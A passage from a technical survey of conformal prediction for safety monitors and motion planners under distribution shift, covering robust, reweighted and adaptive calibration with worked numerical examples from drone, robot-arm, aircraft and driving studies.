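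coverage in operation ≥ coverage under calibration conditions − total variation distance.

Coverage in operation, averaged over calibration sets, is therefore at least 1 − δ minus this distance. Suppose 3 per cent of real flights meet gusts that the simulator lacks, and the rest behave as simulated. The distance is then at most 0.03, so a region designed for 95 per cent coverage still has at least 92 per cent.

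Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) prove a more general bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, which also allows dependent data and gradual change. The engineer gives each recording i a fixed weight w(i) between 0 and 1 and uses a weighted quantile as the threshold. Let d(i) be the total variation distance between the list of K + 1 scores and the same list with the i-th and the new score swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

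Σ w(i)d(i) / (1 + Σ w(i)).

If 500 recent recordings have d = 0.01 and 500 old ones have d = 0.1, the loss of coverage with equal weights is at most 5.5 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the old recordings to 0.2 lowers this bound to 2.5 points (own calculation). The engineer rarely knows d(i), but the bound justifies giving less weight to recordings she trusts less.

### A stricter level for a bounded shift

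*Robust conformal prediction*, which Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Validation*, builds the possible loss into the threshold. The engineer assumes that the shift is no larger than some ε and calibrates at a stricter level. For total variation, the threshold is the quantile of the K scores at level

(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε).

Calibrating for a limited change of conditions is ordinary calibration with δ − ε in place of δ. Coverage under the calibration conditions is then at least 1 − δ + ε, so it remains at least 1 − δ if the change lowers it by up to ε.

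With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.02 gives a level of 97.1 per cent, and the threshold moves from the 951st to the 971st score. If the designer also wants 99 per cent confidence that the calibration set is not unlucky, the binomial calculation with a failure probability of 0.03 gives the 983rd score (own calculation). With ε = 0.05, the level exceeds 100 per cent and no finite region exists. More recordings wouldn't help, because the assumption then allows 5 per cent of cases to have arbitrarily large errors. The minimum number of recordings rises from 19 without a shift to 33 for ε = 0.02 and 99 for ε = 0.04 (own calculation).

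Total variation is one of a family of measures called *f-divergences*. Let r be the ratio of the probability density in operation to the density under calibration conditions. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) under calibration conditions, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives total variation.

To correct for another f-divergence, the engineer needs the worst coverage that the assumed shift permits. A region with original coverage q can fall to coverage z only if

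q · f(z/q) + (1 − q) · f((1 − z)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε.

She raises q until the smallest permitted z equals 1 − δ and adds a small correction for the finite number of recordings. For total variation, the left side is |q − z|.

The choice of f can determine whether the corrected region is finite. Suppose a forecast error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation grows from 3 metres in calibration to 3.5 metres in operation. The 95 per cent radius from calibration is 5.9 metres, but it covers only 90.7 per cent of errors in operation. A radius of 6.9 metres would restore 95 per cent coverage. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.074, which is larger than δ = 0.05, so a correction based on it gives no finite region. The χ² divergence, with f(r) = (r − 1)², is 0.072 for the same change. A correction based on it raises the level to 98.4 per cent and the radius to 7.2 metres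 (own calculation, assuming a very large calibration set).

The χ² correction assumes that operation includes no situation that had probability zero in calibration. If such a situation can occur, however rarely, the χ² divergence between the operating and calibration distributions is infinite. Total variation allows new situations and accounts for them only by how often they occur. It is therefore better suited to calibration in a simulator that omits some events, but it is more conservative than necessary when every error grows a little.

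### Where ε comes from

Before deployment, the engineer has no scores from operation to compare with the calibration scores, and so cannot check ε. Two distributions may agree on every simulated flight and differ only in a kind of weather the simulator doesn't include.

After deployment, measuring ε takes more data than recalibrating on recordings from operation, which removes the need for ε. Estimating the share of scores below every possible threshold to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 18,400 independent recordings under the standard distribution-free inequality (own calculation). Ordinary calibration needs only 19 for 95 per cent coverage, or 90 with the margin for an unlucky calibration set. An engineer with a hundred recordings from operation should therefore calibrate on them.

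An engineer who knows what will change can sometimes calculate ε. If a robot's deployment will differ from its simulation only in where objects start, the distance between the two distributions of starting positions limits the distance between the two distributions of scores. She can also measure how much the scores differed between cities where the fleet already drives, and assume that the next city will differ by no more than that. Both methods depend on judgement about what the new conditions will be like.

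An allowance that suits a mild shift can be too small for a stronger one. Long and colleagues tested this with an image classifier, aiming for 90 per cent coverage on photographs with added noise and blur. They chose the allowance so that one corrected method reached the target at the mildest of five levels of corruption. Another method, which also protects against an unlucky calibration set, met its guarantee at the two mildest levels, but all methods did worse at the stronger levels. Without correction, coverage under one type of noise fell from 87 to 50 per cent.

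It may be more honest to use ε to report how much shift a chosen threshold tolerates. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a threshold at the 971st score tolerates a total variation distance of 0.02, and even one at the largest score tolerates only 0.049 (own calculation). A reviewer can then discuss whether a specific change, such as winter weather, is likely to exceed that distance.

### Robust monitors for an aircraft and a robot arm

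In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) apply the correction to both the direct and the indirect monitor. In the direct monitor, the corrected threshold replaces C, which reduces the lower bound on the robustness ρ. The indirect monitor uses a single scaled score for the whole path.

The single score is especially useful under a shift. The union bound gives a finite region only if the shift ε is smaller than δ/H. In one of their tests, with δ = 0.2 and H = 13 forecast steps, that limit is 0.015, while the estimated shift was 0.076 (own calculation), so the union bound would have given no finite region.

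Their first test used the altitude of an F-16 in one simulated flight, with independent noise added at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for operation. An LSTM trained on 500 trajectories forecast the last five steps, and the aircraft had to stay at or above 60 feet. They estimated ε to be 0.142 by computing the scores for 1,000 trajectories of each kind, fitting a smooth density to each set of scores and measuring the total variation distance between the two densities.

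Comparing scores instead of whole trajectories was essential here. The small difference in noise adds up over all 106 steps, so the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is about 0.7 (own calculation). With δ = 0.2, an ε that large would rule out a finite region. By the data processing inequality, the distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the trajectory distributions.

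Zhao and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with 2,000 calibration and 100 test trajectories. The direct monitor reached the target of 80 per cent coverage only with the correction. The indirect monitors reached it with or without the correction because they were already more cautious. The correction required a threshold at the 94.2 per cent level of the calibration scores instead of the 80 per cent level (own calculation).

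In the second test, a simulated Franka robot arm carries a small box to a target and must move it slowly near a human inspector. The box starts at a random point in a square with 20-centimetre sides. In operation, the square shifts by one centimetre in both directions. An LSTM trained on 192 trajectories forecasts the rest of the movement. Zhao and colleagues compared 800 trajectories from each setting and obtained ε = 0.051 for the direct monitor and 0.076 for the indirect ones, which used shortened trajectories. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, these values raise the level from 80 per cent to about 85 per cent for the direct monitor and 88 per cent for the indirect ones (own calculation).

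The engineer could have found an upper limit for ε here without running the arm. The two squares overlap on 90.25 per cent of their area, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is 0.0975 (own calculation). Leaving aside the failed grasps that Zhao and colleagues excluded, both estimates are below this limit, as they should be if only the starting positions change.

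The corrected indirect monitors again had coverage above 80 per cent, and their lower bounds on ρ were less conservative than those of the earlier method with the union bound. The better score therefore more than offset the conservatism added by protecting against a shift of this size.

These tests confirm the theory when ε is known, but they don't show how to obtain ε. An engineer who had 800 trajectories from operation wouldn't need a robust correction. Zhao and colleagues explain that they estimated ε only to validate the method and that in practice it can be a tuning parameter, as in robust control.

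*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to groups of agents and tests them in a drone-swarm simulator with several trajectory predictors. It uses a logic that can also express spatial requirements, such as which drones can communicate with one another. Its example of a shift is a hostile drone that ignores the common control strategy. If every deployed swarm contained such a drone and no calibration swarm did, the trajectory distributions in calibration and deployment could be almost completely different. The prediction region would then be finite only if the hostile drone changed the scores little enough, and its operator has every reason to change them as much as possible.

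Good results under a shift can also come without a guarantee. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) calibrate an F-16 throttle filter in normal conditions and test it with added noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model. In the hardest scenario, the aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 for a simpler filter and 12 with no filter. They treat the robust correction as optional and do not measure coverage, so their claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee under a shift goes beyond this evidence.

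### Reweighting the recordings

Sometimes only the mix of situations changes. The calibration recordings may come mostly from light traffic, while the monitor will often be used in dense traffic. If the same past leads to the same distribution of futures in both settings, the change is a *covariate shift*, and the engineer can correct for it by weighting the recordings.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the past x is in operation than in calibration. For a new past x, recording i receives the share

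w(x(i)) / (w(x(1)) + … + w(x(K)) + w(x)),

and the infinite score for the new case receives the rest. The threshold is the same kind of weighted quantile as in localised conformal prediction, here at level 1 − δ. Marginal coverage in operation is then at least 1 − δ, without any assumption about the size of the shift.

In an invented example, 80 per cent of calibration traffic is light and 20 per cent dense, but traffic in operation is half light and half dense. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for light traffic and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for dense. The engineer has eight recordings from light traffic, with errors between 0.3 and 1.1 metres, and two from dense traffic, with errors of 1.4 and 2.0 metres. For δ = 0.2, ordinary calibration selects the ninth-smallest error, 1.4 metres.

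The ten weights add up to 10. In dense traffic, the new case adds 2.5, so the scores up to the threshold must have a total weight of at least 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. The running total reaches 10 only at the largest score, so the radius is 2.0 metres. In light traffic, the total weight is 10.625 and the required weight is 8.5, which again gives a radius of 2.0 metres. For δ = 0.1, the radius in dense traffic is infinite because the infinite score alone has 20 per cent of the weight, which is more than δ.

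Unequal weights also make the data less informative. By a common measure, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, these ten recordings are as informative as about 6.4 equally weighted ones (own calculation).

The guarantee requires correct ratios. If the weights are based on 50 per cent dense traffic in operation but the actual share is 80 per cent, they describe a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the real one, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 80 to 50 per cent (own calculation). For detailed pasts, such as two seconds of positions for every road user, the ratios are hard to estimate and can become extreme. If a past could never occur in calibration, its ratio is infinite and no calibration recording can represent it.

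Engineers often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish pasts recorded in calibration from pasts recorded in operation. This helps in medicine, where the outcome may take years to appear. The outcome of a two-second forecast is known two seconds later, so an engineer who has pasts from operation nearly always has the futures too and can calibrate on them. Weighting is therefore most useful for monitors when the ratios come from another source, such as traffic counts or weather statistics, or when the engineer chose how often each scenario appears in a simulator.

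Changing the mix of recordings does not help if people react differently to the same situation, because the relation between past and future motion has then changed. For example, drivers in another city may leave smaller gaps, and simulated pedestrians may never hesitate.

### Shifts measured in metres

Total variation treats an error that grows by a centimetre the same as one that grows by a kilometre. Wasserstein distances instead measure how far cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. Long and colleagues use the strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any case may move. For scores, it equals the largest gap between corresponding percentiles of the two distributions. If every percentile shifts by at most d metres, adding d to the threshold preserves coverage.

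This suits a sensor with a bounded additional error. But in the example with standard deviations of 3 and 3.5 metres, the gap grows without limit towards the highest percentiles, so the distance is infinite.

The *Lévy–Prokhorov* model combines the two ideas by letting every case move by up to d metres and a share s of cases move arbitrarily far. The engineer raises the level by about s and then adds d to the threshold. In the same example, d = 1.25 metres and s = 0.012 describe the shift, and the radius for 95 per cent coverage becomes 7.5 metres (own calculation, again with a very large calibration set). The model reduces to the ∞-Wasserstein distance when s = 0 and to total variation when d = 0. The engineer has to justify two numbers instead of one, but each has a concrete meaning she can discuss with a sensor supplier or a traffic planner.

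### Boston to Singapore, and straight driving to turning

Long and colleagues tested these corrections on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore. Their predictor is a simple physical model that takes two seconds of a road user's motion and extrapolates the next six at constant speed and heading. The score is the distance between the predicted and true positions at the end of those six seconds, and its median is 9.4 metres. They calibrated on 1,000 trajectories at a time, aiming for 90 per cent coverage, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

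Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the 90th percentile of the error, which was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. Long and colleagues explain that this model's error depends on how the road users move and not on the city. The result is therefore weak evidence about a trained network, which may have learned the layout of Boston's junctions or that traffic there keeps to the right.

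With calibration on straight driving and testing on turns, the 90th percentile rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, and the uncorrected region covered only 66.9 per cent of the turning cases. The table shows the corrected regions, some of which include a margin intended to keep coverage at 90 per cent for at least nine calibration sets in ten.

| Correction | Allowed shift | Coverage on turns | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Radius |
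|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Wasserstein, with margin | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, average coverage only | 5 m and 5% of cases | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, with margin | 5 m and 5% of cases | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

All three corrections reached the target, but the one in the second row did so partly by luck. It assumed that the ∞-Wasserstein distance was at most 8 metres, but the distance is at least 9.5 metres because the 90th percentiles differ by that much. The margin for an unlucky calibration set added almost 3 metres, which made up for the error (own calculation).

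Coverage fell by about 23 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the score distributions is at least 0.23. With δ = 0.1, a correction based on total variation alone would have given no finite region for a shift of that size (own calculation).

The test also shows that robust corrections are better kept for changes that no recording contains. The engineer already has recordings of turns, so she can calibrate on them separately. This gives a radius of about 30 metres for turns, leaves the radius for straight driving at about 20 metres, and requires no assumption about the shift. A robust correction enlarges the region for both turns and straight driving.

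### Calibrating on generated scenarios

An engineer can make the shift smaller by generating calibration data for the current conditions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this for a car that plans its path among other road users. They assume that the behaviour of the others depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model learns from recordings how the forecast errors vary with this quantity. In operation, the procedure is:

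1. Measure the observable quantity over a short initial period.
2. Generate forecast errors for that value with the diffusion model.
3. Combine the errors into K scores, each the largest scaled error over all times, forecast steps and road users, and compute C.
4. Enlarge C by a robust correction for the remaining difference between generated and real scores.

Generating errors directly takes less computation than generating whole trajectories and running the predictor on them. However, the model generates the error for each step and road user separately, while real errors along one path tend to be large or small together. The largest generated error can therefore have a different distribution from the largest real one, and the correction in step 4 must also cover this difference.

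Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users. The observed quantity was the average sideways speed of these two road users. The ten test environments differed in where the road users were heading, and the diffusion model was trained on data from every second environment. Four of the other five lay between training environments, so the test mainly shows that the model can interpolate.

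When the car planned its whole path at the start, calibration on one fixed set of conditions led to frequent safety violations. Generated scores without the correction also led to some violations. With the correction, coverage reached the 90 per cent target in all ten environments, and there were almost no violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for all versions, even where coverage was poor.

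Rahaman and colleagues estimate the size of the correction from a few recordings made under the current conditions or, if there are none, under the most similar conditions. They acknowledge that nobody can know the remaining shift without prior knowledge. The method therefore reduces the allowance an engineer has to justify if the observed quantity captures what has changed. If a new traffic law changes how drivers behave but not their sideways speed, the model will generate errors for the old behaviour.

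Computation time is another limit. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 scores raised the total to just under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, although it is longer than the eighth-of-a-second steps in which their simulated car moves.

The engineer also learns nothing more about the real environment by generating more scores. She can generate a million scores and calculate C for a failure probability of one in 100,000, but the scores reflect only what the diffusion model has learned. If the model learned from 500 recordings, they probably don't include an event that happens once in 10,000 drives.

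## Updating during operation, and acting on the forecast

A monitor collects scores from real trajectories as it operates. If its prediction regions have missed the true trajectory too often, it can enlarge the next one without estimating how far conditions have shifted. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for doing this, with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data.

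### Adjusting the level after each outcome

The rule changes the failure probability that the monitor uses to compute its threshold. Let δ(t) be its value at time t, and let miss(t) be 1 if the true state fell outside the region and 0 if it did not. After each outcome, the monitor sets

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − miss(t)),

where δ is the intended failure probability, as before, and γ is a step size. C(t) is the usual threshold for the recorded scores, with δ(t) in place of δ. A miss lowers δ(t) and so enlarges the next region, while a hit raises δ(t) slightly.

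In an invented example, δ, γ and δ(1) are all 0.05, and the monitor uses a fixed set of 999 recorded scores.

| Step | δ(t) | Rank of threshold | Radius | Actual error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 950th | 2.0 m | 1.2 m | hit |
| 2 | 0.0525 | 948th | 1.9 m | 2.6 m | miss |
| 3 | 0.005 | 995th | 3.1 m | 3.4 m | miss |
| 4 | −0.0425 | none | infinite | 3.0 m | hit |
| 5 | −0.04 | none | infinite | 1.1 m | hit |

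Each miss lowers δ(t) by 0.0475 and each hit raises it by 0.0025, so it takes 19 hits to make up for one miss. After two misses in a row, the region stays infinite until step 21, which leaves the monitor without a usable region for 1.8 seconds at ten updates a second.

### The bound on the average

δ(t) cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the region is infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and δ(t) rises. Above 1 the region is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and δ(t) falls. Since one update changes δ(t) by less than γ, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

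Adding up T updates gives

δ(T+1) = δ(1) + γT(δ − average miss rate).

Solving for the average miss rate and inserting the limits on δ(T+1) gives the bound of Gibbs and Candès:

|average miss rate − δ| ≤ (max(δ(1), 1 − δ(1)) + γ)/(γT).

For the values in the example, the bound is 20 percentage points after 100 updates, which take ten seconds at ten updates a second, and 2 points after 1,000. A bound of 20 points around a target of 5 per cent seems almost worthless.

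However, most of that gap allows for regions that are too large. The miss rate can exceed δ only if δ(T+1) is below δ(1), and then by at most (δ(1) + γ)/(γT), which is 2/T here. The monitor therefore misses at most seven times in the first 100 steps, five as intended and two extra (own calculation). With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, there could be up to eleven extra misses. They chose this value because δ(t) then fluctuates less but still follows real changes.

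They tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, with δ = 0.1. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive rule kept coverage close to 90 per cent. The adaptive rule also did well on the other eleven stocks. But they measured coverage over two-year windows, so a week of poor coverage could go unnoticed.

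### What a correct average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. Average coverage doesn't give the probability that the region is correct at any particular moment, and misses may cluster. Suppose δ(t) has climbed to 0.3 during a quiet stretch of road. If traffic then changes abruptly, the region can miss seven times in a row before it becomes infinite (own calculation). The average allows for these misses because there were so few before, but that earlier accuracy doesn't protect a pedestrian who steps out during the run of misses.

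A monitor can meet the target without using its forecasts. If it repeatedly returns 19 infinite regions followed by an empty one, its miss rate is exactly 5 per cent. A very large γ pushes the adaptive rule towards the same behaviour, because δ(t) is then mostly below 0 or above 1. The bound is tightest in this case, approaching 1/T as γ grows (own calculation). As with a fixed threshold, the miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful.

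As a precaution, a monitor can use the larger of two thresholds, a fixed one from offline calibration and the adaptive one. The resulting region misses the true trajectory only when both individual regions would. It therefore keeps the ordinary guarantee while conditions match the calibration data, and the limit on extra misses when they don't. The region can't shrink below the fixed one when forecasts turn out better than expected, but that seems acceptable for a safety monitor.

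### Other update rules

The best γ depends on how quickly conditions change, which the engineer rarely knows. Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes in parallel in a follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Each step size has its own δ(t), and the monitor uses an average of these values, weighted towards the step sizes with the best recent coverage.

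*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) borrows from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady. Its basic form, quantile tracking, adjusts the threshold itself:

C(t+1) = C(t) + η(miss(t) − δ).

With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2 metres, a miss enlarges the radius by 19 centimetres and a hit shrinks it by 1 centimetre. Two misses in a row no longer produce an infinite region, but the radius can adapt slowly. If errors suddenly jump from below 2 metres to 5, a 2-metre radius takes 16 misses to catch up (own calculation). *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes scaling η to the range of recent scores, which makes the steps larger once big errors have appeared.

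Quantile tracking is the proportional, or P, part of the controller. The integral part, I, adds a correction that grows with the accumulated excess of misses over the target. The part labelled D is a second model that predicts the next score's quantile, for example from a daily pattern in the errors. According to *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the P part needs only bounded scores to keep long-run coverage. Positions on a road are bounded, but the bound may be many metres, and average coverage can take longer to settle when the bound is larger.

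### A drone that learns from late scores

A forecast for H steps ahead can be scored only H steps later. At ten steps a second, a two-second forecast made now can't affect the threshold until 20 steps have passed, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in that time.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, handle the delay by keeping a separate δ(t) and threshold for each forecast step h. At every time step, their system does the following:

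1. Observe the moving obstacle and compare its position with the forecasts made 1, 2, …, H steps ago.
2. Update δ(t) and the threshold for each h from the corresponding error.
3. Forecast the next H positions.
4. Plan controls that keep the vehicle outside the region around each forecast position.
5. Apply only the first control, and start again.

Steps 3 to 5 are *model predictive control*, a standard method that replans continually. The monitor's region now constrains the vehicle's own path.

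The average guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, made h steps ahead, the update compares the old forecast with the current threshold, but the planner used the threshold from h steps earlier. Scoring each forecast against the region the planner actually used would restore an average guarantee. However, when δ(t) falls below zero, up to h − 1 earlier forecasts have not yet been scored, and all of them may miss. With γ and δ(1) at 0.05, this raises the limit on extra misses from 2 to h + 1, or 21 for a forecast 20 steps ahead (own calculation).

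A planner cannot avoid an infinite region, so Dixit and colleagues cap the threshold at the largest error the obstacle's acceleration allows. They also keep δ(t) between 0 and 1. This weakens the argument for the average, because a value below zero records misses that later hits have to make up for. In the five-step example, limiting δ(t) this way would make the infinite region last one step instead of 18.

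Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each setting. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked ten steps ahead. The adaptive method combined ten step sizes between 0.0008 and 0.13. The table compares the adaptive regions with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and a Kalman filter, which assumes bell-shaped errors. Each cell gives results for δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05.

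| Regions | Planner found a valid plan | Frisbee avoided, given a valid plan | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% / 80.9% | 99.2% / 100% | 2.91 / 2.74 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% / 90.3% | 100% / 100% | 14.2 / 4.97 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% / 97.6% | 100% / 100% | 5.27 / 4.25 |

The adaptive regions let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, so it made smaller detours. But the planner found no valid plan in 16 to 19 per cent of the throws, compared with about 3 per cent for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large. Their safety theorem assumes a valid plan at every step, so it doesn't apply to those throws. On these figures, the Kalman filter looks like the safer choice for this drone.

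A planner therefore needs an alternative when no plan passes. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, also uses delayed errors to update a threshold for each forecast step, but checks every plan before executing it. If the plan fails, the robot tries a library of fallback actions and then emergency braking, each of which must pass the same check.

### When people respond to the planner

Once the prediction region influences the vehicle's path, it can also influence how the people nearby move. A car that keeps a wide margin slows down early, and pedestrians may then cross in front of it. Recordings made with a more assertive car contain few such crossings, so their scores are not exchangeable with scores from the more cautious car.

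Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) exclude this effect in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* by assuming that the vehicle's controls and path do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories (Assumption 1). They consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously enough not to alter what pedestrians do.

Under this assumption, calibration can happen entirely offline. Their controller uses the union bound to calibrate the one-step forecasts jointly over the whole journey. If it finds a valid plan at every step, the vehicle keeps its distance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is stronger than an average over time steps because it limits the share of journeys with any violation.

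In CARLA tests at a junction with four pedestrians, using 1,500 calibration trajectories and δ = 0.05, the car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. The journey had 60 planning steps, but there was only enough data to divide δ among 30, so the bound on the probability of a violation over the full journey is 10 per cent instead of 5 (own calculation). The planner also used a slightly relaxed distance constraint so that it always had a solution. Each run used pedestrian trajectories from the test set, so the result doesn't show what happens when pedestrians react to the car.

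Adaptive updating doesn't need Assumption 1, because its bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including those the planner causes. But its guarantee is still an average. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that a robot would need a long warm-up among real people before that average meant much.

### Recalibrating under the new policy

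One remedy is to collect the calibration data with the planner that will be in use, but the data determine the radius, the radius changes the planner, and the new planner changes the data again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat this cycle until it settles. They start with a radius of zero, run the planner among the other agents, calibrate on the resulting trajectories, move the radius most of the way to the new value, and run the planner again.

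Suppose calibration under a planner with radius r gives a new radius of 0.6 + 0.5r metres. If the radius starts at zero and each new value is adopted in full, it becomes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and then 1.125 metres, and approaches 1.2, where recalibrating no longer changes it. Binny and Dixit prove convergence if the combined sensitivity, here 0.5, is below 1. Above 1, a small change in the radius can produce a larger one in the next round, so the process may never converge.

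They simulated two and three vehicles that avoid one another, with 200 test runs in each case. "Misses" is the share of positions outside the regions, which should be at most 15 per cent for two vehicles and 10 per cent for three. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions / misses / success | Three vehicles: collisions / misses / success |
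|---|---|---|
| No region | 43.0% / – / 57.0% | 35.2% / – / 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% / 0.3% / 90.5% | 2.3% / 40.4% / 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% / 12.4% / 96.5% | 1.0% / 11.0% / 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retrained predictor | 1.5% / 4.1% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 7.1% / 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the prediction regions far too large with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too small with three. Feedback can therefore make old regions too small as well as too large. Repeated calibration corrected most of the error in both cases, but with three vehicles the miss rate stayed slightly above the allowed level unless the predictor was also retrained.

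With three vehicles and no retraining, the radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran further rounds after the stopping rule was met. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. The safety guarantee applies at a stable fixed point, so a small change in the radii between two rounds isn't enough to establish the guarantee. The method should also be run in a simulator, because its first round uses no margin, and 43 per cent of the two-vehicle runs without a margin ended in a collision.

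In Huang and colleagues' method, the robot repeats the cycle before each movement. It makes a plan, simulates how the surrounding people would react, calibrates on the simulated reactions and replans. A penalty on large changes between plans helps the process settle. The calibration then matches the current plan, but the simulated people follow ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. If real pedestrians are less cooperative, the regions have the same weakness as any others calibrated in a simulator.

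### Limiting the effect of each update

On a real road, every intermediate planner has to be safe. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes starting with a radius large enough to be safe and reducing it gradually. After each round, the method calibrates on new data and adds an allowance for the reaction to the next change of plan.

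Let κ be the furthest that another agent's path can move, in metres, when the planner's radius changes by one metre. If r is the present radius and C the threshold from the latest data, the new radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ C + κ|r′ − r|.

The second term is a shift measured in metres, as in the Wasserstein correction, but here the engineer controls its size. When C is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

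r′ = (C + κr)/(1 + κ).

In their test with a drone among five others, the starting radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first threshold was about 1.31 metres. The formula gives a new radius of (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, well above the 1.31 metres that the data alone would give. After five rounds, the radius had fallen to about 1.02 metres, and coverage had stayed above the 90 per cent target.

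The allowance mattered more in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. With the allowance, the radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target. When the radius was recalibrated after each round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds but recovered once the radius stopped changing. Calibrating only once, on data from a pedestrian who didn't react, gave a radius of 0.54, and coverage fell to nearly zero.

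The drone test provides less evidence about safety, because none of the four methods caused a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had been trained to avoid everyone. Their proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the value of 0.6, even though the radius did settle.

The main obstacle to using this method among people is finding κ, which is derived from limits on how strongly each agent responds to the vehicle's position and controls. Nobody knows those limits for pedestrians. A person may ignore a car until it reaches a certain distance and then jump back, so that a tiny change in the vehicle's plan causes a large change in the person's path. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

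### Weighting for feedback

Fannjiang and colleagues use weights to address the problem in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022). In their setting, a model learns from measured molecules and then proposes new ones, so the distribution of new inputs depends on the training data. Ordinary weighting for covariate shift assumes no such dependence.

For a car, the input would be the observed past and the planned manoeuvre. Suppose the car passed pedestrians quickly in a randomly chosen half of the calibration runs and slowly in the rest, while the deployed planner passes quickly in 80 per cent of cases. Ordinary weighting would give recordings of quick passes a weight of 1.6 and those of slow passes 0.4. But how often the planner passes quickly depends on the calibrated radius, which in turn depends on the recordings. The method therefore computes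 each recording's weight for the policy that would have resulted if that recording had been the new case.

The reaction can be of any size, as long as the change is still a covariate shift when the manoeuvre is treated as part of the input. The engineer must also know how likely the planner is to choose each manoeuvre. Most planners always choose the same plan in the same situation, and the calibration runs may never have included that plan. The method therefore works best for planners that choose among a few manoeuvres, all of which the engineer has tried at random during calibration.

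Wang et al. (2026) instead give the planned controls to the predictor, so the pedestrian's forecast path changes with the car's plan, and use robust conformal prediction to account for the remaining shift. If the predictor learns the pedestrian's reaction well, the allowance for that shift can be smaller. However, learned components can weaken the guarantee. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a robot that estimates its safety margin with a neural network during operation, and reports that the robot did not exactly meet its 99 per cent safety target.

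*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) notes that some pedestrians make room for a robot while others keep walking, and that those who yield may depart from the forecast by leaving the robot more space. A distance-based score counts this as an error and enlarges the region, which makes the robot more cautious around the people who accommodate it. The direct monitor's score, ρ̂ − ρ, avoids this because it is positive only when the outcome is less safe than the forecast.

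## Testing a calibrated monitor

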